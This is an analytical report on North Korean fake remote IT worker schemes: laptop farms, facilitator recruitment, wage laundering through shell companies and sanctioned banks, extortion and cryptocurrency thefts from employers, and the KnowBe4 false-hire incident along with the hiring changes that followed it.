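Matthew Knoot ran a small laptop farm from his homes in Nashville, Tennessee, between about July 2022 and August 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* (May 2026) gives the fullest account of the case. The conspirators stole the identity of an American, whom prosecutors call Andrew M., and used it to get jobs with at least four companies. The Star's *US man accused of helping thousands of North Koreans get remote-work jobs* (2024) lists a media company in New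 York, another in Virginia, a technology company in Portland and a British financial institution. The "thousands" in its headline fits the scheme as a whole, not Knoot's farm.

The companies mailed laptops addressed to Andrew M. to Knoot's home. Knoot logged on and installed remote desktop programs without permission, which let a North Korean in China work on the companies' networks. Andrew M. appeared to be working in Nashville. A facilitator abroad who went by Yang Di paid Knoot a monthly fee, according to *Justice Department Disrupts North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud Schemes*, the U.S. Department of Justice's August 2024 announcement of the charges.

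Knoot received $15,100, a little under $1,200 a month. The employers paid more than $250,000 in wages over the same period. The 2024 announcement gave that sum as the earnings of each worker, but the 2026 account gives it as the total for the farm. The employers also spent more than $500,000 on auditing and repairing their devices and networks. A company that discovers a false hire has to check everything that person could have reached, whether or not they stole anything. The fraud also affected the real Andrew M., because the conspirators had most or all of the wages reported to the tax and social security authorities under his name.

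The farm operated until FBI agents searched Knoot's home on 8 August 2023. Knoot then made false statements to investigators and destroyed evidence. Prosecutors charged him a year later, and on 1 May 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and a year of supervised release. The judge also ordered him to forfeit $15,100 and to pay the companies another $15,100 in restitution, about 3% of what they spent on the clean-up.

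### More farms with fewer laptops

One search ended every job that depended on Knoot. A search of a larger farm could end more, as with Christina Chapman's in Arizona, which served jobs at more than 300 companies. The FBI reports that IT workers now spread their laptops across more farms, with fewer at each.

The average number of devices reported per site fell over three rounds of searches. The Record reported that the FBI found more than 70 laptops and remote access devices at eight locations in October 2024, or about nine per site. In June 2025 the FBI seized about 137 laptops in 21 searches, or between six and seven per site. In September 2026 agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and took 187 laptops and KVM devices, or fewer than five per home, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operation Lonestar Roundup dismantles North Korean IT worker network* (2026).

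These figures are only a rough guide to the trend, because the 2025 count leaves out KVM devices and the FBI may have become better at finding small farms. The 187 devices also don't amount to 187 jobs, since that total includes KVM devices, which are not anyone's work computer. The head of the FBI's Dallas office said that each seized laptop potentially represents one company.

Small farms make more work for the police because agents have to identify and search every home, and each search cuts off fewer jobs. At the 2024 average of nine devices per site, the FBI could have collected the devices it seized in Texas in about 21 searches instead of more than 40. A house with one or two company laptops also looks much like any remote worker's home. iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* reported that researchers expected the disruption from the Texas searches to be short-lived.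 Prosecutors announced two arrests soon afterwards, but the Justice Department did not say whether they were connected to the searches (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*).

Spreading the laptops out also has drawbacks for the IT workers, because someone has to recruit, supply and pay more hosts. Kejia Wang did this for hosts in New Jersey, New York and California, and kept track of how many laptops each had and how much money each brought in. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Kejia Wang* lists 117 packages that arrived at his New Jersey home between June 2022 and June 2024, addressed to dozens of different people. He passed many of the laptops on to other hosts and paid the hosts from his own bank account, with notes such as "September CA laptops" and "November Electric". An investigator who finds a manager like Wang can follow the parcels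 and payments to the other homes, so small farms are most useful to the IT workers if no single facilitator connects them.

### Who becomes a facilitator

Like the Nisos cell, other teams look for facilitators who need money. Gerut describes recruiters looking for them in online forums for recovering gambling addicts and in a Reddit group for people who hold several jobs at once. Evan Gordenker, an investigator at Palo Alto Networks, said a typical recruiter claims to be a Japanese developer who needs someone to be the face of a company in the United States for $200 a week. Some people agree within minutes and upload their identity documents. According to the FBI, IT workers also post fake advertisements for freelance work, such as receiving laptops or attending an interview.

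Other hosts join through people they already know. Kejia Wang's host in New York was a close friend. The host in California recruited two more people in 2024, one a sibling and the other an active-duty member of the US military with a Secret security clearance. The FBI says IT workers seek out serving members of the military to host laptops.

Facilitators also work outside the United States. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Gerut that the company had seen laptop farms from Western Europe to Romania and Poland. CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker* describes accomplices in Japan, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates who manage farms, forge identities or launder money.

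American facilitators usually receive a small part of what the workers earn.

| Facilitators | Period | What they received | Wages in the case | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew Knoot | July 2022 to August 2023 | $15,100 | Over $250,000 | About 6% |
| Erick Prince | June 2020 to August 2024 | $89,000 | Over $943,000 | About 9% |
| Kejia Wang, Zhenxing Wang and at least four others | 2021 to October 2024 | At least $696,000 | At least $5 million | About 14% |

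Besides hosting laptops, Prince used his company, Taggcar, to supply supposedly certified IT workers to employers. Others took part in the same scheme, so his share was only part of what the help cost. Chapman's cut was far lower, about 1% of the workers' pay. In the Wang case, the California host received about $18,700 over eleven months and the New York host about $36,500 over a year, although some of this reimbursed them for shipping and other costs. Hosts probably get less than the half-share that the Nisos cell offered for a lent identity because they are easier to replace and do not have to put their own names on the job.

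Most hosts must realise something is wrong, because they receive computers in other people's names and log in to company accounts that do not belong to them. Fewer know who is behind the scheme. Prosecutors say both Wangs knew the workers were abroad, used false identities and were defrauding employers, but that only Kejia Wang knew they worked for North Korea. He had travelled to Shenyang and Dandong in 2023 and met a Chinese national who managed an IT company in North Korea.

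The workers tell their helpers little about themselves. Aidan Raney, a security investigator who posed as a willing American accomplice, dealt with three or four workers who all called themselves "Ben". A helper who believes the cover story may still be committing a crime. The FBI warns that hosting laptops or sitting interviews for these workers is illegal, and that unwitting helpers can also be investigated.

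The FBI reports that IT workers have also threatened American facilitators with violence to try to make them continue. Greig reports that the workers have hired other facilitators in the United States to intimidate people in person, both at farm operators' homes and at companies that had hired the workers. Some of these hired facilitators threatened companies that had removed the workers' accounts. The FBI does not say how often this happens. A host who wants to stop is a particular problem for the workers because the host has the laptops and can unplug them, return them or call the police.

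### From payroll to North Korea

The employer also expects an American employee to have an American bank account. The July 2026 *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* warns that IT workers often try to avoid direct deposit and ask for money transfers or cryptocurrency. That may work with a freelance client, but it would stand out in the payroll department of a large American company. The IT workers in the Wang case accepted direct deposit, then immediately had the money moved to where their employers couldn't see it.

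A worker posing as "Thomas H." gave a Californian software company the details of an account at an American bank, so the payments looked to the company like an ordinary domestic salary. They went into an online money transfer account that a person in Taiwan had registered. The company paid almost $199,000 this way between January 2023 and May 2024. The wages of "William D." went the same way, into the account of a trading company in Shenyang.

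Other salaries went through shell companies. Kejia Wang registered Hopana Tech in January 2021, on the instructions of the Chinese manager he later met, and registered Tony WKJ the following year. Both companies claimed to develop software. A company account can collect several workers' pay, and it also provides an explanation when the names on a payment and the account differ.

This explanation worked at least once. In September 2023 an employee of a payment company asked Wang why an employer had sent Tony WKJ the wages of "Wandee C.". Wang replied that Wandee was Tony WKJ's engineer, outsourced to the employer, but Tony WKJ had no employees and Wandee's identity was stolen. Money from employers kept arriving in the account until August 2024.

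American employers paid about $465,000 into Hopana Tech's bank account between January 2022 and April 2024. Prosecutors traced about $376,000 of it, or 81%, to twelve transfers abroad of between $20,000 and $50,000 each. Ten went to technology companies in Shenyang with accounts at the Bank of China, and two went to a Chinese facilitator's account in Hong Kong.

A larger account, in the name of Tony WKJ, received over $1.6 million. Its foreign transfers went to a food trading company's account in Dubai in 2021 and to companies in Shenyang from 2022. Wang moved most of the rest into accounts in his own name and also sent some of that money abroad.

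After this point, the evidence comes mainly from the US Treasury. In November 2025, the department's *Treasury Sanctions DPRK Bankers and Institutions Involved in Laundering Cybercrime Proceeds* said that workers from the Mangyongdae computer company used Chinese citizens to do their banking and hide where the money came from. The same round of sanctions covered Ryujong Credit Bank, which sends foreign currency to North Korea and handles transactions for North Koreans working abroad, and several representatives of North Korean banks in China and Russia. When pay passes through a Chinese account holder and then a North Korean banker, no transfer has to show an American salary going to Pyongyang.

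Some of the money becomes cryptocurrency on the way. In March 2026 the U.S. Department of the Treasury sanctioned Nguyen Quang Viet, the head of a Vietnamese company, for converting about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans over two years. Some of that money came from workers for the North Korean company Amnokgang.

In October 2026 Treasury added two Russians, Ilya Boykov and Vitold Obertas, to its sanctions list for allegedly laundering money for Amnokgang. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) puts each man's total at about $3.5 million in cryptocurrency. *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity* (Newsroom America, 2026), which closely follows Treasury's announcement, lists nearly $2 million in cryptocurrency conversions and at least $1.25 million in other currencies for Obertas, so his cryptocurrency total is probably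 lower than Greig reports.

Team leaders collect some of the pay and send it to North Korea themselves. Treasury says Kim Ki Hyok, who leads a delegation of IT workers in Russia, has transferred at least $500,000 there since 2024. Another leader, Kim Hyo Dong, moved over $100,000. The October sanctions also named the First Financial and Technical Development Center, a North Korean company that allegedly manages millions of dollars earned by workers in Russia.

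Treasury gives names and totals but, unlike the prosecutors in the Wang case, usually does not publish the individual transfers behind the totals. Its sanctions are government decisions, not court verdicts. They are good evidence of the kinds of people involved but cover little of the money. Nguyen, Boykov and Obertas together converted roughly $9 million over about three years, and some of Nguyen's conversions may have nothing to do with IT workers. The lowest estimate of the scheme's revenue is $250 million a year.

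Sanctions freeze any property the targets have in the United States and bar Americans from dealing with them. Foreign banks that knowingly handle significant transactions for the targets also risk losing access to American banks. Reuters' *US sanctions N. Korean network accused of defrauding businesses* (2026) reported that Australia and the European Union had imposed North Korea-related sanctions the same month.

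A bank can enforce sanctions only if it knows who its customer is. The Hacker News' *U.S. Treasury Sanctions DPRK IT-Worker Scheme* (2025) reported that Treasury had sanctioned Kim Se Un and a front company, Korea Sobaeksu Trading Company, in July 2025. In March 2026 Treasury sanctioned two of Kim's associates, one for helping to open bank accounts and the other for probably letting Kim open accounts in the associate's name. A bank that checked only the account holder's name against the sanctions list would not have detected Kim's use of such an account.

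## What the workers do once they are inside

Much of what the IT workers do inside a company is the work they were hired to do. The most detailed record of their activity is the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Jong Song Hwa* (2024), an indictment filed in St. Louis that charges fourteen North Koreans from two linked companies, Yanbian Silverstar in China and Volasys Silverstar in Russia. It describes seven of the group's jobs from hiring to dismissal.

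| Employer | Period | Wages | Why it ended | Demand afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company, Oregon | October 2021 to February 2022 | About $59,000 | Not stated | $10,000; employer refused |
| Talent firm, Texas | March 2022 to February 2023 | About $50,000 | Worker had outsourced the job | About $2,200; employer refused |
| App company, North Carolina | December 2018 to July 2022 | About $148,000 | Poor work | None mentioned |
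| Streaming technology company, Iowa | October 2021 to April 2022 | About $95,000 | Not stated | None mentioned |
| Technology company, California, through a staffing firm | October 2021 | About $2,000 | Someone in China had used the laptop | None mentioned |
| Faith-based non-profit, Indiana | 7 to 22 June 2021 | Not stated | Not stated | Unpaid salary; employer paid $2,730 |
| Child mental health non-profit, New York | January 2020 to July 2022 | At least $158,000 | FBI warned the employer | None mentioned |

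The indictment mentions no theft or threat in four of the seven cases, and two of those four workers drew a salary for years. The six employers whose wage payments are known paid about $512,000 in total. The three demands totaled about $15,000 and brought in $2,730.

### Screen recordings

In its October 2026 notice, the FBI states that IT workers "almost always exfiltrate data", meaning they copy it out of the company. This is because most of them have to record their screens so their supervisors can track their daily work.

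The worker makes the recording on their own device, which can be several connections away from the employer's laptop, so security software on the laptop detects no recording program or file copying.

The recordings can capture anything the worker has on screen, though the FBI does not list what they contain. For a developer, that could include source code, internal chats, customer records, design documents and video meetings. It could also include passwords and access keys shown in plain text, as keys sometimes are in configuration files. A key can be more useful to a thief than code seen on screen, because it works for anyone who has it until the company replaces it. An employer who closes a dismissed worker's account without replacing those keys may still be exposed.

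A recording shows only what the worker opened, and it is much less useful than a copy of the files. The FBI does not say how long supervisors keep the recordings or whether anyone else in North Korea watches them. Its statement is good evidence that information leaves the company in nearly every placement, but not of how often anyone uses it.

### Source code and extortion

Developers usually need a copy of a company's source code to do their work, so a worker who wants to steal code may not have to break into anything. In the Justice Department's St. Louis case, dismissed workers threatened to publish what they had taken, and in all three cases they published it on a public website for software developers.

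The Oregon company thought it had hired an American called M.A., but it had interviewed a different American. The team then paid that person about $1,000 a week to impersonate M.A. while two North Koreans did the work. The company ended the contract on 18 February 2022. On 7 March one of the North Koreans, Sok Kwang Hyok, demanded $10,000, and two days later he published the company's information. Prosecutors put the damage at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

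The Texas firm demanded the names of the people doing its worker's job. The worker, Hyon Chol Song, replied by asking for about $2,200 and published the firm's information the same day. The non-profit in Indiana dismissed Cho Chung Pom after two weeks. The same day, he demanded his salary for the last pay period, published source code on a website, and took it down after receiving $2,730. The non-profit had no way to make him delete his own copy.

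The two smaller demands look more like disputes over a last pay cheque than planned extortion. But on orders from the team's managers, the workers sent extortion payments to North Korean-controlled accounts in the same way as their salaries.

A later case looks more deliberate. In mid-2024 a contractor began copying a company's data almost immediately after starting work, according to an investigation by the security firm Secureworks, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea Escalates Fake IT Worker Schemes to Extort Employers*. The company dismissed the contractor for poor performance. It then received emails containing samples of the stolen data and demanding six figures in cryptocurrency, Business Insider reported. It is unclear whether the company paid. Revenge cannot be the whole explanation, because the contractor took the data long before the dismissal.

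The Record reported in January 2025 that, according to the FBI, more workers were trying to extort companies as law enforcement scrutiny increased. That makes sense if the workers' main aim is money, because a worker who expects to lose the job soon has less future salary to risk by attempting extortion.

### The defence contractor in California

The most serious known theft of data by a false hire took place in early 2024. The victim, which the U.S. Department of Justice calls only Company C, is the Californian defence contractor that hired "William D." and "Christopher M.". It develops AI-powered equipment and technologies. The indictment describes the theft in its account of a third false hire, who used the stolen identity of an American called Lan Duc N. and also went by "Jason".

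The group had already used the Lan Duc N. identity at a semiconductor distributor in Massachusetts, where someone worked under that name from January to November 2023 and earned about $118,000. The indictment mentions no theft there. On 7 December, two weeks after the distributor's last wage payment, the group applied to the defence contractor as both Lan Duc N. and William D.

The contractor hired "Lan Duc N." as a full-time remote software engineer on 9 January 2024. Zhenxing Wang, who hosted the new hire's laptop in New Jersey, set up remote access to it on 19 January. Between then and 2 April, "an overseas co-conspirator" controlled the laptop and downloaded files from the contractor's servers.

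The files contained technical data and other information, some of it marked as controlled under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules on exporting military technology. The separate charges against Kejia Wang, to which he later pleaded guilty, describe the controlled information as "clearly marked as such" (U.S. Department of Justice).

The two dates cover almost the whole period the group had remote access to that laptop. They do not show whether the downloader took everything at once or came back repeatedly. By the time the group's wages stopped on 4 April, the contractor had paid the three personas about $77,000. It also incurred about $106,200 in network and device repairs, legal fees and other losses, but that figure is a poor guide to what the data was worth.

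The court papers give little evidence of why the group took the files. According to the indictment's introduction, many of the files related to sensitive US military technology, but prosecutors do not say what the technology was, how many files the group took or where the files went. Neither court paper mentions stolen AI models, although the contractor's products use AI. Neither mentions a ransom demand, which sets this case apart from the extortion in St. Louis.

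### Cryptocurrency thefts in Atlanta and Serbia

A worker who can move a company's money can steal it without threatening anyone. The Justice Department's *United States of America v. Kim Kwang Jin* (2025) charges four North Koreans with stealing cryptocurrency from two employers in early 2022. The four travelled on North Korean documents, including to the United Arab Emirates, and lived and worked together. These are still allegations, and the men were at large when prosecutors announced the charges.

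Kim Kwang Jin joined a blockchain company in Atlanta in December 2020, using the stolen identity of a person called P.S. and a false Portuguese identity card with his own photograph. The company's founder, Marlon Williams, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (*Atlanta crypto biz owner caught up in fraud*, 2025) that he knew Kim as "Pemba", a developer in his thirties who lived in Dubai with his girlfriend. They spoke every day and often talked about their personal lives on video calls, but never met in person.

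Williams gave Kim minor tasks at first, then promoted him to chief technology officer. Kim could then hire and supervise other developers, and he apparently brought in people from his own circle. He also regularly transferred large amounts of cryptocurrency for the company without problems.

The company kept cryptocurrency in funding pools controlled by *smart contracts*, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out transactions automatically. Kim had access to the code because the company had employed him to develop it. On 29 March 2022 he changed the withdrawal rules in the code of two smart contracts, one on the Ethereum blockchain and one on Polygon. That day and the next, he moved about 4.1 million ELIXIR tokens, 229,000 MATIC and 111,000 START, together worth about $740,000, to an address he controlled.

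Kim told Williams on Telegram that the strange transactions had started after he reorganised his code on GitHub. Williams accused him of theft, which Kim denied. Williams says $30,000 had disappeared earlier and estimates the total loss at more than $1 million. The developers vanished after he threatened to go to the FBI. WSB Radio reported that he learned North Korea was behind the theft only when FBI agents visited his office in early 2025.

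The Justice Department's account of the Serbian theft is similar, except that the victim made an extra identity check. In May 2021, Jong Pong Ju used a false Malaysian identity card to join a company that developed virtual tokens, under the name "Bryan Cho". In October he recommended a developer called "Peter Xiao", who was in fact his teammate Chang Nam Il, and the founder hired him.

In January 2022 the owner asked Jong, who was using the name "Bryan Cho", for a video to prove his identity before giving him more access to the company's currency. On 25 January Jong sent one in which he held up a forged Malaysian driving licence and stated his false name and the date. The video showed only that a living person matched the card. On 11 February Jong transferred tokens worth about 60 ether, or $175,680, to himself. He told the founder that he had accidentally left a private key, the secret code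 that controls the currency, in a file on GitHub.

The team sent the stolen money through Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency to disguise where it came from. Some of it then reached exchange accounts that Chang and the fourth man, Kang Tae Bok, had opened with forged Malaysian cards. About 20 ether from Serbia went to Chang's account, and about one bitcoin went to Kang's after the Atlanta theft.

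The two thefts total about $916,000, which the Atlanta prosecutors rounded up in the Justice Department's *Four North Koreans Charged in Nearly $1 Million Cryptocurrency Theft Scheme*. US Attorney Theodore Hertzberg called the scheme "a long-con", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The timing offers some support for the idea that the thefts were planned from the start, because Kang opened his account in January 2021, only weeks after Kim started work in Atlanta and fourteen months before the theft there. However, a team paid partly in cryptocurrency might need such an account anyway. Kim may also have decided to steal only when he saw how much he controlled. The $740,000 he took was more than six years' pay at $10,000 a month.

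### Opening the door to hackers

There is less public evidence that IT workers pass their access to North Korea's hacking units. US agencies warned in 2022 that workers had enabled intrusions by other North Korean actors, and the Justice Department repeated the warning in the St. Louis indictment without naming a case. ITPro's *FBI issues guidance for enterprises* quotes a January 2025 FBI notice saying that workers "facilitate cyber criminal activities", but this also does not document a handover with a date and a victim. The worker whom the security-training company KnowBe4 hired in 2024 put malware on the company's laptop, but that alone does not show that a hacking unit planned to use it.

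CrowdStrike attributed about half of the documented "hands-on-keyboard" intrusions at US technology companies in a year to North Koreans posing as remote workers and recruiters, according to ARY News' *North Korean hackers behind half of US tech cyber intrusions, CrowdStrike reveals* (2026). In these intrusions, a person controls the machine directly instead of relying on automated malware. The figure combines people on the payroll with fake recruiters who attack from outside, and it counts intrusions rather than thefts or handovers to hackers.

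CrowdStrike calls the IT workers Famous Chollima. THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) describes a campaign in which Famous Chollima used malicious scripts in AI development tools to attack cryptocurrency and blockchain companies. This could mean that the IT workers also hack companies that never hired them, or that the name covers more than one team.

### A wage business or standing access?

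Some analysts see the scheme as a way to earn wages, in which workers steal when it is convenient or when an employer catches them. Others emphasise that it gives a hostile state access to foreign companies.

The security company Sophos says in *NICKEL TAPESTRY expands fraudulent worker operations* that the workers' primary aim is to earn salaries, and that extortion is a secondary source of money, especially after they are fired. Flare calls revenue their "overriding motivation" in *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat*, but accepts that some teams steal.

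The way managers judged the workers in the Justice Department's St. Louis case supports this view. They tracked interviews, jobs, revenue, new accounts and the number of Americans recruited to help, but the indictment does not list stolen data among these measures. The managers also held "socialism competitions", with prizes for the workers who brought in the most money. The two companies earned at least $88 million in about six years with at least 130 workers, or roughly $9,400 per worker per month. This average is rough because some workers may not have worked for the whole period, but it is close to the $10,000 that their leader demanded.

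The workers' choice of employers also suggests that they are not looking for particular secrets. Recorded Future tracked one group of workers and found that about 41% of the companies they applied to were in IT and software and 26% in staffing and consulting, industries with many remote programming jobs. An intelligence service seeking particular secrets would probably be more selective than the cells that apply for almost everything, although software suppliers and staffing firms can also provide a route to their clients.

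The theft from the defence contractor is the best evidence for the second view, because stealing marked military files without a known ransom demand is hard to explain as a way of earning money. North Korea's weapons programmes could use such files, and several of the bodies that run IT workers belong to those programmes. The U.S. Department of Justice also says that the Wang group looked for jobs at "cleared defense contractors", companies approved to handle classified information, and built personas to match.

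Other signs of intelligence collection are weaker. *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* (Alger, 2026) reports that an unnamed US federal agency hired a North Korean IT worker, but the worker may only have wanted the salary. Recorded Future sees signs of overlap between IT workers and several state hacking groups. It warns that this overlap could allow intelligence collection, but that is not evidence that anyone has used their access this way.

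The cryptocurrency thefts are weak evidence of whether the workers serve a wage business or an intelligence service, because both would want the money. The thefts were also small compared with those by North Korea's hackers. The Justice Department says the military hacking group APT38 carried out four heists in 2023, worth between $37 million and $138 million each, and treats them as a separate scheme from the IT work. Even the smallest heist brought in about forty times as much as the Atlanta and Serbian thefts together.

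There is no reliable figure for how often a placement leads to theft. Prosecutors in St. Louis described seven placements, three of which ended in extortion, but they probably chose some of those cases because of the extortion. The Wang group got jobs at more than 100 companies, and the court papers describe one theft of files in detail. That suggests a minimum rate of roughly 1%. The true rate could be far higher, because many employers never discover the false hire, and those that do may struggle to tell theft from the copying that any developer does. If screen recordings count as theft, the FBI's statement implies that nearly every placement involves it.

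The wage explanation fits most of the evidence better than espionage does. Managers set targets in dollars, many workers do ordinary jobs for as long as they can, and the known extortion often follows dismissal. But the state that collects the wages also directs the workers, so it can ask for files whenever one of them gets a job somewhere useful, even if it didn't plan the placement as espionage. A worker who turned down better pay to stay close to valuable secrets would be strong evidence of a more deliberate intelligence operation, but no such worker appears in these cases.

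## The KnowBe4 hiring, step by step

KnowBe4, a company in Clearwater, Florida, trains other companies' staff to spot phishing emails and similar tricks. In July 2024 it sent a laptop to a new remote engineer, and someone tried to load malware onto the laptop as soon as it started up. KnowBe4 concluded that it had hired a North Korean IT worker. On 23 July, eight days after the malware attempt, its founder and chief executive, Stu Sjouwerman, made the case public in *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (2024).

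Almost everything known about the case comes from KnowBe4, which sells security training and needed to reassure its customers. Within days, Sjouwerman's *How The Whole World Now Knows About Fake North Korean IT Workers* (2024) reported over 125,000 views and plans for a training module called "Secure Hiring". News reports such as Axios' *North Korean workers infiltrate cyber industry* relied heavily on the company's posts, and an FBI investigation limited what Sjouwerman could publish. KnowBe4's staff also disagree about several details, some of which affect what other employers should learn from the case.

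### Checks on the applicant

KnowBe4 was hiring a principal software engineer for its internal IT team for AI. Several North Koreans applied, though the company did not realise it at the time, according to The Daily Upside's *How to Avoid Hiring a North Korean Spy as a ‘Remote Employee’*. The fullest account of the applicant KnowBe4 hired is *North Korean Fake Employees Are Everywhere!*, a September 2024 white paper by Roger Grimes, a company spokesman. The applicant used the name Kyle and claimed to be a US-born citizen of Asian ancestry who had studied in Hong Kong and worked for several large American companies.

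Different employees interviewed Kyle in four separate Zoom calls. KnowBe4 also used a technical assessment, according to IT Brief UK's *How KnowBe4 stopped a North Korean hacker from joining the company*, and personality and cognitive tests, according to Sjouwerman's later SC Media column, *Four lessons learned from our experience*. These tested whether the person on screen could do the job, and apparently that person could. Sjouwerman wrote in October, in *North Korean IT Worker Threat* (2024), that the interviewee had very likely held the jobs on the résumé, but he gave no evidence for this. The interviews could not show who would use the laptop.

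Sjouwerman saw no sign of AI in the interviews. His colleague Martin Kraemer told IT Brief UK a month later that the interviewee had "used techniques to avoid detection", but did not say what they were.

KnowBe4 also compared the interviewee's face with a photograph the applicant had supplied. They matched because somebody had used AI to put the interviewee's face onto a stock photograph of a stranger in glasses and formal clothes. The comparison could only have caught an applicant who sent in somebody else's face. In his first post, Sjouwerman called the picture the application photo, but he and Grimes later said it was for the company's personnel system. Grimes adds that Kyle submitted it during onboarding, in which case it played no part in getting the job.

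The identity card was a separate forgery. It carried a real American's details, and the forger had changed only the photo. Investigators who advised KnowBe4 said it was better than the forgeries they had received. KnowBe4 could not detect a good forgery, so the card seemed to link the interviewee's face to a real person's name.

The background check then searched that name, mainly for criminal records and other traditional warning signs, and came back clear because the real person's record was clean. Grimes says the company knew about North Korean applicants and had trusted the check to catch invented identities, but had not expected a real person's identity. The I-9 check on the right to work had the same weakness. KnowBe4 used E-Verify, a government system that compares the details on the form with official records, and a real person's details match.

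The paperwork may have contained clues. Sjouwerman admitted in his first post that the names were inconsistent, and he warned other employers to look for conflicting addresses and dates of birth.

The references were very positive, but KnowBe4 had contacted them only by email. The supposed former managers at major companies all used Gmail addresses, according to The Star's *Firm in US accidentally hires North Korean hacker* (2024). The check therefore showed only that someone at those addresses would recommend Kyle.

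### A stolen identity or a lent one?

Sjouwerman and Grimes both wrote that the scheme used the American's identity without permission. But in August 2024 The Star reported, from an interview with Grimes, that the American knowingly took part in the scheme and took the drug test in person. TechRadar's *North Korean spy successfully managed to infiltrate cybersecurity training firm* reported that Brian Jack, KnowBe4's chief information security officer, said the company did not know whether the American had taken part.

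The answer matters for other employers because a better document check might find an altered photo but would not catch an owner who shows a genuine card. Jack's position seems safest, because Grimes gave both versions within about a month and did not explain the change.

### The laptop's delivery

Kyle gave a plausible excuse for having the laptop, a Mac, sent to an address that was not on the application and was in a different state from the one where Kyle claimed to live. KnowBe4 agreed, and also sent a YubiKey, a small hardware key that employees need to log in. The key prevents a stranger from logging in with a stolen password, but it could not help here because KnowBe4 had issued it to the false hire.

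Two accounts differ on who received the laptop. Sjouwerman implied that UPS delivered it to a house, where anyone present could sign for it. According to The Star, an unknown person collected it from a UPS facility, using an ID with Kyle's name but a different picture. Either way, nobody compared the person who received the laptop with the person in the interviews.

### Twenty-five minutes on 15 July

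The first alerts came at 9:55 p.m. Florida time, which was 9:55 the next morning in China. Someone was trying to install password-stealing malware on the Mac from a USB device. When that failed, they tried again from a server on the local network. They also tried to alter the files that record a user's session.

KnowBe4 had installed *endpoint detection and response* (EDR) software on the Mac to record activity and flag suspicious behaviour. The software blocked the malware and alerted the security operations centre, the team that monitors the company's systems. Within minutes, a member of the team messaged Kyle on Slack to offer help, in case there was an innocent explanation.

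Whoever answered said they had been following a guide to fix a slow router and that this might have caused a compromise. The alerts did not fit that explanation. According to Sjouwerman's column for SC Media, the team asked to see the guide and suggested an audio call. Kyle claimed to be unavailable, then stopped replying. At about 10:20 p.m. the team cut the laptop off from the company network.

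The EDR software stopped the malware, but the conversation made the team suspect the employee. An honest new hire can also download something dangerous, but would probably have taken the call.

The team later found a KVM device running the operating system of the Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. Sjouwerman's first post said Kyle had used a Raspberry Pi to download the malware. This could have been the same device.

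KnowBe4 then used Google Lens, an image search tool, to trace the altered photo to the stock picture. It shared its data with Mandiant and the FBI, which linked something in the résumé to another case. This link is the strongest published evidence that North Korea was behind the hire, though Sjouwerman's account is the only source for it.

KnowBe4 fired Kyle for breaking company policy and asked for the laptop back. To the company's surprise, it came back, and it then went to the FBI. The delivery records led KnowBe4 to the address of the laptop farm and the American helping there. Sjouwerman says the farm was the first of its kind found in that state.

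### What the new account could reach

KnowBe4 (2024) said in an FAQ that new employees start with email, Slack, Zoom and not much else. Grimes adds that they can also use a restricted training system with no real customer data. The laptop was factory-new and had only security and management software on it. New hires get access to KnowBe4's main platform only after onboarding, which takes a week or more, and Kyle was on the first day.

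The company says it lost no data, mainly because the account had access to almost nothing. Its review found that the user had opened only their own inbox, although somebody must also have used Slack to answer the security team. The laptop's logs would not show whether anyone had recorded the screen through the KVM device, but 25 minutes of onboarding would have revealed little. The company's claim is plausible, though outsiders cannot check the logs.

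### Why load malware on the first day?

KnowBe4 guessed in its FAQ that the hire wanted passwords or other browser data left by a previous user of the laptop. Companies often reissue laptops, and a colleague's saved login could have given the hire access to systems that a new account could not reach. This laptop was new, so it held no such data.

IT Brew's *Vetting tips for the remote IT hire* (2024) gives a different explanation from Jack, who thought an American helper at the laptop farm had run the malware while struggling to set up the remote connection. This would explain why someone ran unauthorised software on the first evening, but not why they chose a program that steals passwords. The Star quoted Grimes as saying the company did not understand why they took such a risk. He wondered whether someone had botched the operation.

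The malware makes this case a poor guide to how employers catch IT workers. Grimes writes that most of them just do the job. *Six signs North Korea has agents in your company* (Michael Barnhart, 2025) describes remote workers who meet every deadline, ask no questions and one day vanish. According to the Department of Justice, Matthew Knoot's laptop farm in Nashville operated for about a year with ordinary remote desktop software.

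KnowBe4 detected malware, and found the false identity and the remote control of its laptop only after it started investigating. A patient worker would have finished the training, joined the AI team and received more access. Nothing KnowBe4 has published suggests that its checks would have caught such a worker soon. The case is good evidence for limiting new employees' access, but that protection weakens as they earn trust.

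### Changes to hiring

By October 2024 KnowBe4 had made or started ten changes. The table shows how the main ones relate to Kyle's case.

| Change | Kyle's case |
|---|---|
| Speak to referees by phone | KnowBe4 had only emailed them |
| Look up whether phone numbers are internet-based | The referees' numbers were |
| Use a new identity-checking firm that detects forgeries and matches faces | The ID had an altered photo |
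| Ask casual questions, such as a favourite local restaurant | Not known whether anyone asked |
| Interview on video without background blur | Kyle had already appeared on camera |
| Ship only to the address on the application, or to a nearby UPS store that checks ID | Kyle had the laptop sent elsewhere |

Recruiters also learn the warning signs in résumés, look for applicants' social media profiles, and search property and court records if an address seems doubtful. They report any suspicion directly to Jack.

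Sjouwerman says the shipping rule would have prevented the incident, which is true if a courier left the laptop at a house. But if The Star's account is right, somebody had already got past an ID check at a UPS facility, and the new rule could fail in the same way. Sjouwerman acknowledges that workers have found ways around in-person collection and drug tests.

Comparing faces and documents across the whole hiring process would be more likely to catch a substitution like this one. Grimes told The Star that the company now connects the parts of its background check so it can spot different photos on two IDs.

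KnowBe4 did not start interviewing every hire in person, which Sjouwerman says would not scale for a company with remote staff. But in SC Media he advises other employers to have someone they trust interview remote candidates in person. In September, KnowBe4 (2024) also suggested asking candidates for fingerprints, which is not among its own ten changes.

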